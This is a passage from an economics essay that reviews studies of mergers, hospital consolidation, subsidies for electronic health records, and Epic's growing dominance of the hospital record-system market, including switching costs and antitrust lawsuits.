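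Both studies give some support to the case for AI-driven takeovers, because a skilled owner passed on something the target could have copied but hadn't. But the savings are modest. Fuel makes up 79% of a power plant's operating cost, so even the 5% gain saves only about 4% of that cost. At that rate, a target in the earlier takeover example that sells 1,000 units a year at a cost of 100 each would save 4,000 a year, and integration costs of 30,000 would take seven and a half years to recover. AI would have to create much wider gaps between companies than those between power companies before cost savings alone could pay for a takeover with high integration costs.

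### Higher markups in manufacturing

Gains like these are hard to find across the economy as a whole. *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* (Blonigen and Pierce, 2016) linked deals completed between 1998 and 2006 to census records of American factories. Markups at acquired factories rose by between 15% and more than 50% of the average markup, while productivity did not change significantly on average. Buyers did not close weaker factories more often or cut head-office and other non-factory staff.

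Many earlier studies had reported productivity gains from mergers, but they measured output in dollars. By that measure, a factory that raises its price from $10 to $11 and still sells 100 units looks 10% more productive, even though it makes the same number of units from the same inputs.

Blonigen and Pierce separate price from productivity by looking at what a factory spends on an input that it can vary freely, such as materials. For a firm that minimises its costs,

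price ÷ cost of one more unit = (% rise in output from 1% more materials) ÷ (materials' share of revenue).

Suppose that 1% more materials raises output by 0.6% and that materials take 50% of revenue. The price is then 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times the cost of an extra unit. If the materials share falls to 48% after a merger and the 0.6% effect is unchanged, the price rises to 1.25 times that cost. The method depends on correctly estimating how inputs affect output from records that give the value of shipments rather than their quantity. The cotton and power studies could count yarn and electricity directly, so their efficiency results are more secure.

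The studies also contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because firms differ in how much control they have over prices. Cotton spinners had to accept prices set by trading houses and the Osaka exchange, so a buyer could profit only by running the mills it acquired better. Many manufacturers have more control over their prices. Demirer and Karaduman cite a study of ready-mixed concrete in which acquired plants became 6% more productive but prices still rose. Averages can also hide large differences, as the 2% average for power plants does.

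In an interview with ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Blonigen said that mergers within one industry account for the rise in markups. He acknowledged that some of the rise could reflect better products, which the data can't show. He wouldn't be surprised to see similar effects in services but had not studied them. In accounting, I expect the effect to depend on whether clients can easily switch firms.

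### The choice of comparison group

All of these results come from comparing acquired firms with firms that did not change hands, and the choice of comparison firms can determine whether a merger appears to have produced a gain. In a hypothetical example, an accounting practice's cost per tax return falls by 10% after a takeover. Over the same period, costs fell by 4% at practices that nobody tried to buy, so the estimated effect of the takeover is 6 percentage points. But costs fell by 9% at practices whose sale was announced and then collapsed, perhaps because the owners had made the business more efficient to attract a buyer, and compared with those practices the estimated effect is 1 point.

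Blonigen and Pierce tried three comparison groups, each with its own weakness:

- Factories that resembled the acquired ones in the records may still have lacked whatever attracted the buyer.
- Factories whose announced sale fell through are a fair comparison only if the reason had nothing to do with their prospects. A regulator who blocks the deals most likely to raise prices would spoil it.
- Factories that found a buyer some years later may not yet have had the features that made them attractive.

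The direction of the results was the same with all three groups, so the choice of group is unlikely to explain why manufacturing and power plants look so different. Demirer and Karaduman also showed that acquired and other generators had followed parallel trends for three years before the deals.

Local rivals are a poor comparison group for measuring a merger's effect on prices. If the merged firm raises its prices, its rivals can raise theirs too, so the comparison understates the effect. AI creates a similar problem for measuring costs. If the comparison firms subscribe to the same AI model in the same year as the merged firm, the comparison can still show the new owner's effect on costs, but not AI's.

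### Hospital mergers on average

Hospitals have the fullest record of costs, prices and quality after mergers. Schmitt (2017), in *Do Hospital Mergers Reduce Costs?*, compared hospitals acquired between 2000 and 2010 with hospitals that kept their owners. Costs at the acquired hospitals were 4% to 7% lower after the acquisition. Demirer and Karaduman point out that lower costs in studies of this kind can come from cheaper inputs as well as from more efficient work.

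*Mergers and Marginal Costs* (Craig, Grennan and Swanson, 2021) used hospitals' purchase orders from 2009 to 2015 to study how mergers affected spending on supplies. Acquired hospitals made small savings of about $176,000 a year, or 1.5%, mainly by negotiating better prices for the high-tech items that doctors choose themselves. The evidence of savings for acquirers was mixed.

The savings did not necessarily reach patients and insurers. *The Price Ain't Right?* (Cooper, Craig and colleagues, 2019) examined 366 hospital mergers between 2007 and 2011, using claims data from three large insurers. Prices rose by over 6% when the merging hospitals were within five miles of each other, but did not rise detectably when they were more than 25 miles apart. An insurer can bargain for lower prices by threatening to send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but only if that hospital has a different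 owner. The same reasoning would apply more to a roll-up that buys several dental practices in one town than to a chain that buys one practice in each of twenty towns.

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 acquired hospitals with 1,986 others and found no improvement in quality that could be attributed to the mergers. Patients' ratings of their experience fell modestly, equivalent to a drop from about the 50th to the 41st percentile. Thirty-day death and readmission rates did not change significantly. The acquired hospitals did get better at following recommended procedures, but that improvement had begun before the acquisitions.

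Hospitals have also bought many of the practices that send them patients. *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that after such purchases, childbirth prices rose on average by 3.3% for hospitals and 15.1% for physicians, with no discernible change in quality. A hospital that employs the local obstetricians can bargain harder with insurers, because an insurer that drops the hospital may lose the doctors as well.

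A hospital's purchase of a medical practice need not change the HHI in either market, because the two sell different services. The same would be true if an AI vendor bought an accounting practice, so the deal would not reach the usual threshold for a merger of competitors. The vendor could still favour its own practice over others that depend on its software.

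## Did electronic health records drive hospital mergers?

There is better evidence that hospital mergers sped up the adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) than that EHRs caused the mergers. The share of American hospitals with an EHR rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, and nearly 1,000 hospitals changed owners between 2008 and 2014. Some executives connect the two. When Wetzel County Hospital in West Virginia planned to merge with WVU Health, a larger system, Wetzel's chief executive called WVU's EHR "the most important piece of the puzzle" (quoted in Lite).

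### The subsidy for record systems

In February 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of its response to the recession. The act offered up to $27 billion in total to hospitals and clinicians that had a certified record system and met a standard for its "meaningful use", for example by entering prescriptions and allergies electronically. Hospitals that already had a system could claim the money too. From October 2014, hospitals that did not meet the standard faced lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

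Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, set out how much a hospital could expect. For most hospitals, the calculation started from $1.77 million plus $200 for each patient discharged in a year. The government multiplied this sum by the share of the hospital's bed-days that Medicare covered. It did the same for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, if that share was above 10%. A hospital with 10,000 discharges, a Medicare share of 40% and a Medicaid share of 15% would therefore receive

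($1.77 million + $2 million) × (0.40 + 0.15) ≈ $2.07 million

in the first year. The payment fell to 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount over the next three years, for a total of about $5.2 million. An advanced system generally cost more than $10 million, so the hospital still had to find at least half the money itself.

Only hospitals for short-term acute care were eligible, which gave Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) a control group. As Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports, they compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. Among eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2010 and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The estimated effect of the subsidy is the difference between the two increases:

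(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year.

Before the payments began, however, adoption was already rising slowly at eligible hospitals and hardly at all at ineligible ones. New technology often spreads faster once a fair number of users have it, so adoption at the eligible hospitals might have accelerated somewhat even without the payments.

Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing eligible hospitals with one another. They asked whether adoption rose more at independent hospitals whose expected payments were larger relative to their operating costs, and found that it did. The share of independent hospitals with advanced records rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and they estimate that it would have reached 67% without the subsidy. (They counted a hospital as soon as it signed a contract for either electronic ordering or electronic doctors' notes, which is probably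 why their 2008 figure is so much higher than 9.4%.)

On their estimate, adoption would have reached 77% by 2013 anyway, so the subsidy bought about two years. It was also expensive. Payments averaged $6.2 million per adopting hospital, and only 10 of every 77 adopters needed the subsidy to persuade them, so each extra adopter cost the government

$6.2 million × 77 ÷ 10 ≈ $48 million.

An effect of 7.8 points a year would add up to 39 points over five years, far more than the 10 points that Dranove and colleagues found over three. The studies cover different years and define adoption differently, which may explain part of the gap. They both found that the subsidy sped up adoption, but did not establish how many hospitals would never have adopted without it.

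In separate research that Lite cites, Dranove and other co-authors found that hospitals' costs tend to rise for several years after they install a large electronic health record system and to fall only later. Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts reportedly spent $1.2 billion on its new system in 2015, not counting training and maintenance, and some of its hospitals had to see fewer patients while doctors learned to use it. In the early years, an adopter could therefore have higher costs than a rival that waited, whereas the argument that adoption leads to takeovers assumes that adopters have lower costs.

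The subsidy could also have discouraged or encouraged mergers. It helped independent hospitals pay for electronic records without selling themselves, but the threat of lower Medicare payments gave them a reason to join a larger organisation that already met the standard. Independents appear to have caught up, according to Dranove and colleagues' figures. In 2008, 55% of hospitals in larger hospital systems had advanced records, compared with 48% of independents, but by 2011 both groups had reached 77%. Larger hospitals were still more likely to have the most complete records systems. According to *Pre-pandemic assessment*, 84% of hospitals with at least 400 beds had a comprehensive EHR in 2019, compared with 50% of those with fewer than 100.

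Neither study of the subsidy looked at mergers. The payment formula would allow a fairly direct test of whether hospitals that stood to receive more money became more or less likely to sell.

### Faster upgrading after a takeover

Lite examined takeovers and record systems together, using yearly data on more than 5,000 hospitals starting in 2008. Hospitals' record systems were rated on a scale from 0 to 7 devised by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, an industry body. A hospital at stage 0 lacks at least one of the basic systems for its laboratory, pharmacy and radiology. At stage 4, doctors order drugs and tests on a computer that helps them check their decisions, and at stage 5 they also write their notes in structured templates. A hospital at stage 7 has a complete electronic record and can exchange data with outside organisations. The average hospital rose from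 2.9 in 2008 to 5.9 in 2015, or about 0.43 of a stage a year.

In the year after a takeover, the acquired hospital climbed about 0.14 of a stage more than expected from its own history and the national trend, or about a third of a normal year's progress. Over two years, the extra gain was about 0.26 of a stage. Lite got nearly the same one-year figure after reweighting the data to make acquired and other hospitals comparable in size and in whether they had rivals nearby.

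The gain was mostly in targets that started at stage 4 or below, which Lite calls low-capability. They rose 0.30 to 0.34 of a stage more than other low-capability hospitals, depending on the statistical controls. Targets that started at stage 5 or above gained nothing, perhaps because they had little left to install.

The buyer's own records also made a difference. Lite classes a hospital system as high-capability if its best hospital is at stage 5 or above, and reports that such buyers raised a target's yearly progress by about 0.7 of a stage compared with low-capability buyers. Most of that difference comes from targets of low-capability buyers falling behind. Lite's coefficients add up to a gain of only 0.16 to 0.20 of a stage for hospitals that joined a high-capability system, relative to existing members of such systems.

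Hospitals that later changed hands were not upgrading unusually fast before the deals, which supports the view that the takeover caused the acceleration. But the result is fragile, because when Lite controls for each system's typical behaviour, the estimate drops to between 0.06 and 0.08 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Lite reasonably replies that a takeover may speed up investment through better management by the new owner, in which case this control removes part of the effect. The scale also records only what a hospital has installed, so a hospital could reach stage 6 with software its doctors barely use.

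### Did poor records attract buyers?

Faster upgrading after a takeover doesn't show that electronic records motivated the deal, because the buyer may have wanted the hospital for its patients or location and installed new software afterwards. If records did motivate mergers, hospitals with poor systems should have been more likely to be acquired.

Among hospitals in the same state and year, being one stage lower on the capability scale raised the chance of being sold the following year by 0.01 percentage points. This is practically zero, since the usual chance was between 2% and 4%. The estimates therefore don't support the claim in Lite's introduction that low capability is a significant predictor of being bought.

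Comparing each hospital with itself over time gives a larger estimate, 0.3 of a percentage point per stage. At that rate, a hospital three stages lower might have a 4% chance of being bought instead of 3%, a difference that would matter if it were real. But Lite acknowledges that the estimate isn't statistically significant, and the comparison has a built-in bias. If hospitals upgrade faster after a takeover, their record systems will look worse before the sale than after it, even if software played no part in the buyer's decision.

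Among hospitals in the same state and year, each extra stage went with about 11% higher odds that the hospital's parent system would make an acquisition the following year, but this association also vanishes when Lite compares hospitals with themselves over time. A likely explanation is that big, wealthy systems had both better records and more money for takeovers. Lite also counts every hospital in a buying system as an acquirer, so a chain of 50 hospitals that buys one more contributes 50 acquirers to the data.

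The 866 deals for which Lite has data on both sides are a poor match for the prediction that advanced systems will buy backward hospitals:

| Buyer | Low-capability target | High-capability target |
|---|---|---|
| Low-capability system | 561 | 19 |
| High-capability system | 245 | 41 |

Only 245 deals, or 28%, joined a high-capability buyer to a low-capability target. In 561 deals, or 65%, both sides were low-capability. Two such hospitals might still merge because of electronic records, since together they could share the fixed cost of a better system, as Lite suggests. They might just as well merge to bargain with insurers.

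There were many low-capability pairs partly because the average hospital was below stage 4 until 2011, so most possible partners in the early years were low-capability. But high-capability buyers don't seem to have looked for low-capability targets. Of the hospitals they bought, 14% were high-capability, compared with 3% of those that low-capability systems bought. Some of this difference is probably also due to timing, because records improved everywhere and later deals were more likely to join two high-capability parties.

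The number of acquired hospitals in Lite's data rose from 98 in 2012 to 279 in 2013, then fell to 184 in 2014, the year Medicare's penalties began. The 2013 rise may not be a response to the coming penalties, because the takeover of a single chain can add dozens of hospitals to a year's total.

Some hospitals that couldn't afford good record systems may also have closed instead of finding a buyer. *Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption* reports 150 rural closures since 2010, often among the hospitals least able to invest. It also suggests that good technology may make a hospital more attractive to partners, and that new owners may then pay for more of it. If so, a hospital with a poor record system would be less likely to find a buyer, the opposite of Lite's prediction.

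### How many merged hospitals changed vendor

A merger could have moved hospitals onto the same records system even if records had nothing to do with the decision to merge. Healthcare Innovation's *Is the Link Between Hospital Mergers and EHR Consolidation Overstated?* (2019) describes a study by Holmgren and Adler-Milstein (2019) of 88 hospitals that changed owners between 2012 and 2014. By 2016, 31 (35%) had switched to their buyer's main vendor and 39 (44%) still used a different one. The other 18 had used the buyer's main vendor all along.

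Almost all the hospitals that switched did so within two years. But the data cover only two years after the 2014 ownership changes, so some of the 39 may have switched later. Holmgren and Adler-Milstein conclude that regulators should be sceptical when merging hospitals promise benefits from a common record system.

Nearly three-quarters of the 31 hospitals that switched went to Epic or Cerner, two large vendors, so these mergers added slightly to vendor concentration. Those 31 were less than 1% of the 4,720 hospitals in the sample. Lite's data contain more than 500 acquired hospitals for the same three years, which suggests that the sample's 88 are only a fraction of the total. Even if a third of the 500 in Lite's data switched, that would be about 4% of American hospitals. Over several decades such moves could add up, but mergers can explain little of any rapid shift towards a few vendors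 in those years.

In *The Anatomy of a Hospital System Merger*, Gaynor, Sacarny and colleagues (2021) studied one large deal in detail. In 2007, a for-profit hospital chain acquired another chain with 49 hospitals and set out to install its own record system in them. The buyer expected the benefits of integration within two years. None of the acquired hospitals had used the buyer's vendor before. A third of them had the system after three years, and the share levelled off at just under 58% after five. HITECH payments began in 2011, so the subsidy may have helped with the later installations.

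The merged chain did become more uniform in other ways. Many of the acquired hospitals got chief executives who had previously worked for the buyer, and by 2015 the two groups had similar management practices. Gaynor and colleagues compared the chain's results with those of other for-profit hospitals. They found no detectable gain in profits, costs or patient survival at the acquired hospitals. At the buyer's original hospitals, the cost per inpatient stay rose by 10% and profit margins fell by 3.3 percentage points, possibly because managers' attention had shifted to the new hospitals.

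Before the deal, the acquired hospitals had better clinical and financial results than the buyer's own, so they may have had little to gain from adopting its methods. This is another case that doesn't fit the theory that good firms take over bad ones. The deal also shows that a chain can standardise on one vendor without making the whole market more concentrated. The buyer used a niche vendor that few other for-profit hospitals had chosen, so standardising on it did nothing to strengthen the largest vendors.

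### Record costs and the sale of small practices

The cost of electronic health records more plausibly explains why a small medical practice would sell than why a hospital would, because the practice has fewer patients over whom to spread it. Hospital ownership of practices rose from 27.5% in 2008 to 47.2% in 2016, according to Medical Economics' *Patient prices go up as hospitals take over physician practices, reduce competition*.

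Commentators made the connection at the time. Nextgov's *Health IT Is Driving Healthcare Consolidation* (2012) reports a column by Ken Congdon, a trade-press editor, who thought that the cost and time of adopting records were pushing doctors to sell. Congdon expected doctors to own less than a third of practices by 2015. The decline turned out to be slower. In 2024, 42.2% of doctors still worked in practices that doctors owned, according to AMA's *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups*, an analysis by the American Medical Association. (Congdon was counting practices and the association counts doctors, so the comparison is rough.)

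A study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives firmer evidence that independent doctors found record systems a burden. About half of the independent doctors who joined the federal incentive programme between 2011 and 2013 had left it by 2015, compared with less than 20% of doctors who worked for hospitals. The researchers thought the programme's later payments no longer covered the cost of meeting its rules, particularly for doctors without a large organisation to share it. Some doctors may also have left because they retired. But a doctor could leave the programme, accept lower Medicare payments and remain independent, so the figures don't show how many sold their practices.

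In an American Medical Association survey of doctors who had sold a practice in the previous ten years, 70.8% rated the need for better payment rates as an important or very important reason for selling. Access to costly resources followed at 64.9%, and help with insurers' rules and paperwork at 63.6%. Record systems could fall under either of the last two, but AMA's *Reasons that private practices were sold* doesn't list them separately among its six reasons, so the survey can't show how much they mattered. The association also campaigns for higher Medicare payments, which gives it a motive to emphasise the top answer.

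Payment rules gave hospitals a strong reason to buy practices, whatever software the practices used. In 2013, Medicare paid 80% more for an office visit when a hospital billed it as an outpatient service, according to a Medicare Payment Advisory Commission report to Congress cited in AJMC's *Is There Value in Hospital Physician Integration*. At that rate, a hypothetical practice with 3,000 Medicare visits a year at $100 each could bring in $540,000 under hospital ownership instead of $300,000. For record costs to matter as much, the sale would have to save the practice $240,000 a year on its record system.

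Drug discounts had a similar effect. *Trends in Private Equity Acquisition of Orthopaedic Surgery Practices* describes research on 340B, a federal programme that lets participating hospitals buy outpatient drugs at much lower prices. Between 2009 and 2013, those hospitals were markedly more likely to buy independent practices than hospitals outside the programme. Participating hospitals may differ from others in many ways, but this research at least compares hospitals with and without the incentive, whereas the surveys of sellers have no comparison group.

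The evidence on bargaining power comes mainly from prices after the sale. *Are Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Anticompetitive?* reports that childbirth prices rose more after deals that gave the buyer more scope to shut out rivals or win back patients who went elsewhere. These increases don't prove that the owners sold to gain bargaining power, but they are consistent with the sellers' own emphasis on payment rates.

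Record costs and low fees probably reinforced each other, since a practice with shrinking income finds any fixed cost harder to bear. Axios' *Hospitals scoop up physician practices, driving prices up* (2025) names both as pressures on small practices. But differences between specialties suggest that record costs were not the main cause. In the American Medical Association's figures for 2024, 30.7% of cardiologists worked in private practices, compared with 70.4% of ophthalmologists. Both specialties have to keep records, so unless the software is far more expensive for cardiologists, most of that difference must have another cause, perhaps how much more a hospital can charge for the same service.

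## How hospitals became tied to a few record-system vendors

American hospitals quickly came to depend on a few record-system vendors, but mergers explain little of that change. The share of hospital beds using the record system of Epic, a privately owned Wisconsin software company, rose from less than 5% in 2005 to nearly 50% in 2019, according to Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2024) in *Costs of Technological Frictions*. The share of its main rival, Cerner, now Oracle Health after Oracle bought it in 2022, stayed at around 25% for the last five of those years.

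### From many vendors to one leader

At first, the move away from paper gave hospitals more vendors to choose from. Vest, Yoon and Bossak (2013), in *Changes to the electronic health records market*, followed 3,447 hospitals from 2006 to 2010 and calculated the HHI of record vendors in each local market. The number of vendors and the competition between them increased, mostly for small hospitals, while little changed for large ones.

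By then, almost 95% of organisations with over 200 beds had already chosen their main clinical system, according to *Clinical Market Share 2008* (2008) from KLAS, a research firm that tracks hospitals' software purchases. Epic could therefore grow among large hospitals mainly by replacing other vendors. KLAS's *EMR Sales Hit Seven-Year Low in 2008, Prospects Brighter in 2009* (2009) reports that Epic made nearly 40% of new sales to large hospitals in 2008, although vendors signed fewer contracts that year than in any other since KLAS began counting.

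*A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national HHI for record vendors rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 by 2018. The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500 at the time and is now 1,800. The figures appear to come from Holmgren and Apathy's study of hospital vendor concentration between 2012 and 2021. *Who actually comes last in an anticompetitive EHR Market?* (2026), a blog post by Epic's smaller rival Altera Digital Health, describes the same change but says only that it happened before 2021.

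The bed shares that Abulibdeh and colleagues give are consistent with the higher index. By 2018 Epic had 46.5% of beds, and Epic and Cerner together had over 70%, so Cerner had at least 23.5%. Those two vendors alone contribute

46.5² + 23.5² ≈ 2,710.

The table adds later figures from the consultancy Kaufman Hall and from two trade-press reports of KLAS data, *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* in Becker's Hospital Review and *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* in Fierce Healthcare.

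| Year | Share of | Epic | Cerner / Oracle Health | Meditech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | beds | 20.6% | – | – | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| 2018 | beds | 46.5% | – | – | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| 2018 | hospitals | 28% | 26% | – | Kaufman Hall |
| 2024 | beds | 54.9% | 22.1% | 12.7% | Becker's Hospital Review |
| 2024 | hospitals | 42.3% | 22.9% | 14.8% | Becker's Hospital Review |
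| 2025 | beds | 56.9% | – | – | Fierce Healthcare |
| 2025 | hospitals | 43.7% | 21.9% | 14.7% | Fierce Healthcare |

Epic's customers tend to be large hospitals, so its share of beds is higher than its share of hospitals, and the HHI is higher when calculated by beds. By hospitals, the five named vendors, including TruBridge with 7.6% and Altera with 2.9% in 2025, give an HHI of about 2,670. The many small vendors that share the remaining 9.2% add little. By beds, Epic's 56.9% share alone contributes about 3,240 (56.9²).

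None of these figures is a count of patients, though *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies*, a study of record exchange, uses beds as a stand-in. The shares also depend on which hospitals are included. KLAS's shares cover acute care, while Definitive Healthcare, a data company, gives Epic only 37.7% of hospital installations, apparently because it includes more kinds of hospital. KLAS acknowledges in *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* that it may miss some of Oracle Health's new contracts, especially with small hospitals, because Oracle Health has declined for two years to provide a list.

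### Choices, standardisation and departing vendors

Epic grew mainly because hospitals switched to it from other vendors. Dix and colleagues find that 8.4% of hospitals changed vendor in an average year and 49% did so at least once between 2005 and 2019. Many switched because they wanted a better system. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* reviews 40 publications, of which 23 described a move to a more capable system and only four a move between similar ones. The most common move was from software built in-house to Epic.

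Federal deadlines probably strengthened the preference for established vendors. According to a KLAS release in Fierce Healthcare (2010), purchases by large hospitals nearly doubled in 2009, the year of the HITECH subsidy, and the rush left some vendors struggling. Epic already had a $1.8 billion contract with Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group that had chosen it in 2003. A hospital facing a deadline would have had good reason to pick a vendor that had already managed a project of that size.

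Hospitals also looked at what their neighbours used. Among hospitals that switched vendors once, 39% chose the most common vendor in their local market. They may have wanted to exchange records more easily, but as Dix and colleagues point out, that vendor may also have been better in ways their data don't measure.

Abulibdeh and colleagues doubt that Epic leads because its software is better. They cite troubled installations in Norway, Denmark, Finland and at Cambridge University Hospitals in England, where the new system led to ambulance diversions. But they concede that large record-system projects are hard with any vendor, and that the European ones also involved translation and new ways of working. The failures show that Epic's American track record doesn't transfer easily, but are little evidence of whether an American hospital would have done better with Cerner.

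Standardisation inside hospital systems is a separate cause. Among hospitals that belonged to a system and switched vendors once, 69% chose the system's most common vendor. In 2022, Meditech lost 13 hospitals through mergers and standardisation by larger customers, while nine customers left its older products for other vendors and two left its newer product, according to KLAS figures reported by HIT Consultant (2023).

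A hospital system that formed decades ago can still decide to put all its hospitals on one vendor. Counting only the hospitals that switched soon after a takeover therefore understates how much ownership affects the choice of vendor. A single decision by a large owner also covers many hospitals. In 2024, ten large systems chose Epic for 108 hospitals, and two of the ten accounted for 67 of them.

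Epic's Community Connect programme lets small hospitals use its record system without giving up their independence or bearing the cost of a separate installation. Epic won nearly 70% of all hospital vendor decisions in 2024, and HIT Consultant (2025) attributes its lead among small standalone hospitals largely to this programme. Each such contract raises vendor concentration without changing ownership concentration.

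The remaining cause is that some vendors sold their businesses or lost their customers' confidence. Allscripts, once a leading hospital vendor, sold its hospital business in 2022. That business, now called Altera, won one new hospital in 2025, its first since 2023. Oracle's $28.3 billion purchase of Cerner did not raise the HHI, because Oracle had no competing hospital record system. But layoffs and restructuring followed, customer satisfaction fell, and Oracle Health lost a net 74 hospitals in 2024 and 56 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 losses went to Epic. A merger that passes the usual HHI test can still make a market more concentrated if customers dislike the new owner.

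No study divides Epic's growth among the three causes, and they overlap. For example, all three apply when a hospital system leaves Oracle Health because of poor service and puts all its hospitals on Epic.

### What it costs to leave

The $1.2 billion that Partners HealthCare spent on its move to Epic was double its budget, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, who include consultants, training, lost revenue and extra staff. (Other accounts put training on top of that sum.) They present the case as evidence of how hard it is to leave Epic, but Partners was moving to Epic from other systems. It shows what changing vendor costs a large organisation, and leaving Epic would probably involve the same kinds of cost:

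- **Licence and installation.** St. Peter's Health in Montana, with about 120 beds, spent $25 million on moving to Epic in 2023. The Mayo Clinic reportedly spent over $1.5 billion.
- **Data conversion.** Two systems may structure the same information differently. Gettinger and Csatari (2012), in *Transitioning from a legacy EHR to a commercial, vendor-supplied, EHR*, describe a conversion after which staff were still opening the old system a year later, mainly to look up schedules.
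- **Internal connections.** The record system exchanges data with the laboratory, radiology and many other departments, and Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, see these links as a main reason why a change of vendor is so complicated.
- **Retraining.** Staff must learn new routines, and few consultants and trainers have Epic's certification.
- **Lost visits.** Doctors may see fewer patients while they learn, as at Partners.
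- **Neighbouring hospitals.** A hospital that leaves the system its neighbours use makes it harder to exchange records with them.

These costs give a vendor room to raise prices. Suppose St. Peter's expects to keep a system for ten years and its next move would also cost $25 million. That comes to $2.5 million a year before interest, so Epic could charge nearly that much more each year than an equally good rival before switching would save the hospital money. Whether vendors raise prices this way depends on their contracts and on how much they value their reputation with future customers.

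Some customers appear to be stuck. In KLAS's sample of Oracle Health customers, 30% said the vendor wasn't part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said that they might leave or that "they want to leave but can't". But lock-in is far from complete. At a yearly switching rate of 8.4%, the average hospital changes vendor about once every 12 years.

A hospital can also lose the ability to fix its own software. In *From "Local Control" to "Dependency"*, an interview study of organisations that had moved to a single vendor, staff described waiting for the vendor's employees to make changes they had once made quickly themselves, including some that concerned safety. Interviews can't show how often a delay harmed anyone, but these suggest that relying on a single vendor can weaken oversight in ways that a project budget doesn't include.

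### What patients gain from a common system

The main benefit is that hospitals on the same system share records more easily. In 2022, 38% of primary care doctors found it very easy to use information from outside organisations that had the same vendor, compared with 8% for those that had a different one.

Dix and colleagues used Medicare claims in a difference-in-differences study of hospital pairs to test whether sharing a record-system vendor helps patients. When one hospital's switch gave a pair the same vendor, charges for patients transferred between the two fell by 3.7%. Patients referred from one to the other had 2.8% fewer tests and were 11.3% less likely to be hospitalized within 60 days. The results held when the researchers controlled for changes in ownership.

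Transfers between the two hospitals also rose by 8%, and referrals by 9% to 10%. Changing vendors had no such effect when it didn't put both hospitals on the same system, so the disruption of switching is unlikely to explain the result.

But a doctor may now choose where to transfer a patient partly by the hospital's software. The same researchers estimate that 7.5% of transfer patients would go to a different hospital if data exchange between vendors were as good as exchange within one. On average, these patients would travel slightly farther to cheaper and much better hospitals. TechTarget's *Market Leader EHR Implementation Increases Patient Data Exchange* describes another worry, that hospitals outside the dominant network could lose patients and competition between hospitals could weaken.

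Dix and colleagues also simulated a country in which every hospital used Epic, and found that patients and the hospitals that send them would get 61% of the benefit of perfect record exchange. The simulation leaves out any price increase by a vendor with no competitors, so 61% probably overstates the benefit of a monopoly. Common technical standards could bring some of the same benefit and let hospitals keep different vendors.

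Hospitals gain more from sharing a vendor than some other trades would, because they send patients to one another every day. An accounting practice, for example, mostly needs a client's old records once, when the client arrives.

### Rules against blocking records

A vendor that profits from easy exchange of records among its own customers has less reason to help them exchange records with others. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibited information blocking, which is any practice that interferes with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, and set penalties for vendors of up to $1 million per violation. Federal agencies wrote the rules to enforce the ban only in 2020 and 2024, and hospitals and vendors had to comply from April 2021.

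There is little evidence that the ban changed much. In one survey from 2022, after the rules took effect, 32% of hospitals reported that vendors, health-care providers or others had deliberately obstructed information exchange. The practice therefore continued after the ban, but without a comparable earlier figure, it is unclear whether it became rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that very little information about enforcement is public.

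By 2019, before the rules applied, over 80% of hospitals could already send, receive and search for records electronically. Far fewer could add outside information to their own system without retyping it, and exchange between systems from different vendors had improved less than exchange between systems from the same vendor. A vendor can comply with a rule about sending records even if the receiving doctor gets a document that is hard to use.

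The European Union's 2025 European Health Data Space regulation requires vendors, before selling a system, to show in a test environment that it can exchange records. The requirements take effect between 2027 and 2030, so nobody knows yet whether they work, and the cost of testing may deter small vendors.

### The cases against Epic

Three lawsuits accuse Epic of using its position unlawfully. Particle Health, which retrieves patient records for other companies, sued in New York in September 2024. It alleges that Epic cut off some of Particle's customers for more than six months, raised baseless security complaints and blocked access to the records of over 2,800 cancer patients, all to protect Epic's business with insurers. Epic denies this.

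CureIS Healthcare sued Epic in California in May 2025. It alleges that an "Epic-first policy" required Epic's customers to use Epic's product in any category where one existed, and that CureIS lost at least seven customers as a result. Epic disputes this. Both cases were still pending in March 2026, and no court had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

Texas went further in December 2025, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, accused Epic of monopolising the record market itself and of restricting parents' access to their children's records (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). A large market share isn't illegal in the United States, so Texas has to prove that Epic gained or kept its share by unlawful means. Epic's defenders answer such charges by pointing out that no law makes hospitals choose Epic, and that well-advised hospitals keep choosing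 it after comparing alternatives.

Security is the hardest part of these disputes for outsiders to judge, because a vendor that restricts access may be protecting patients, hurting a competitor or both, and its refusal can look the same in each case. In a lawsuit over misuse of exchanged records, Epic accused a company called SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 of them for financial gain. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic later dropped its claims against SelfRx, which said it didn't know who had taken the records.

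### AI tools built into the record

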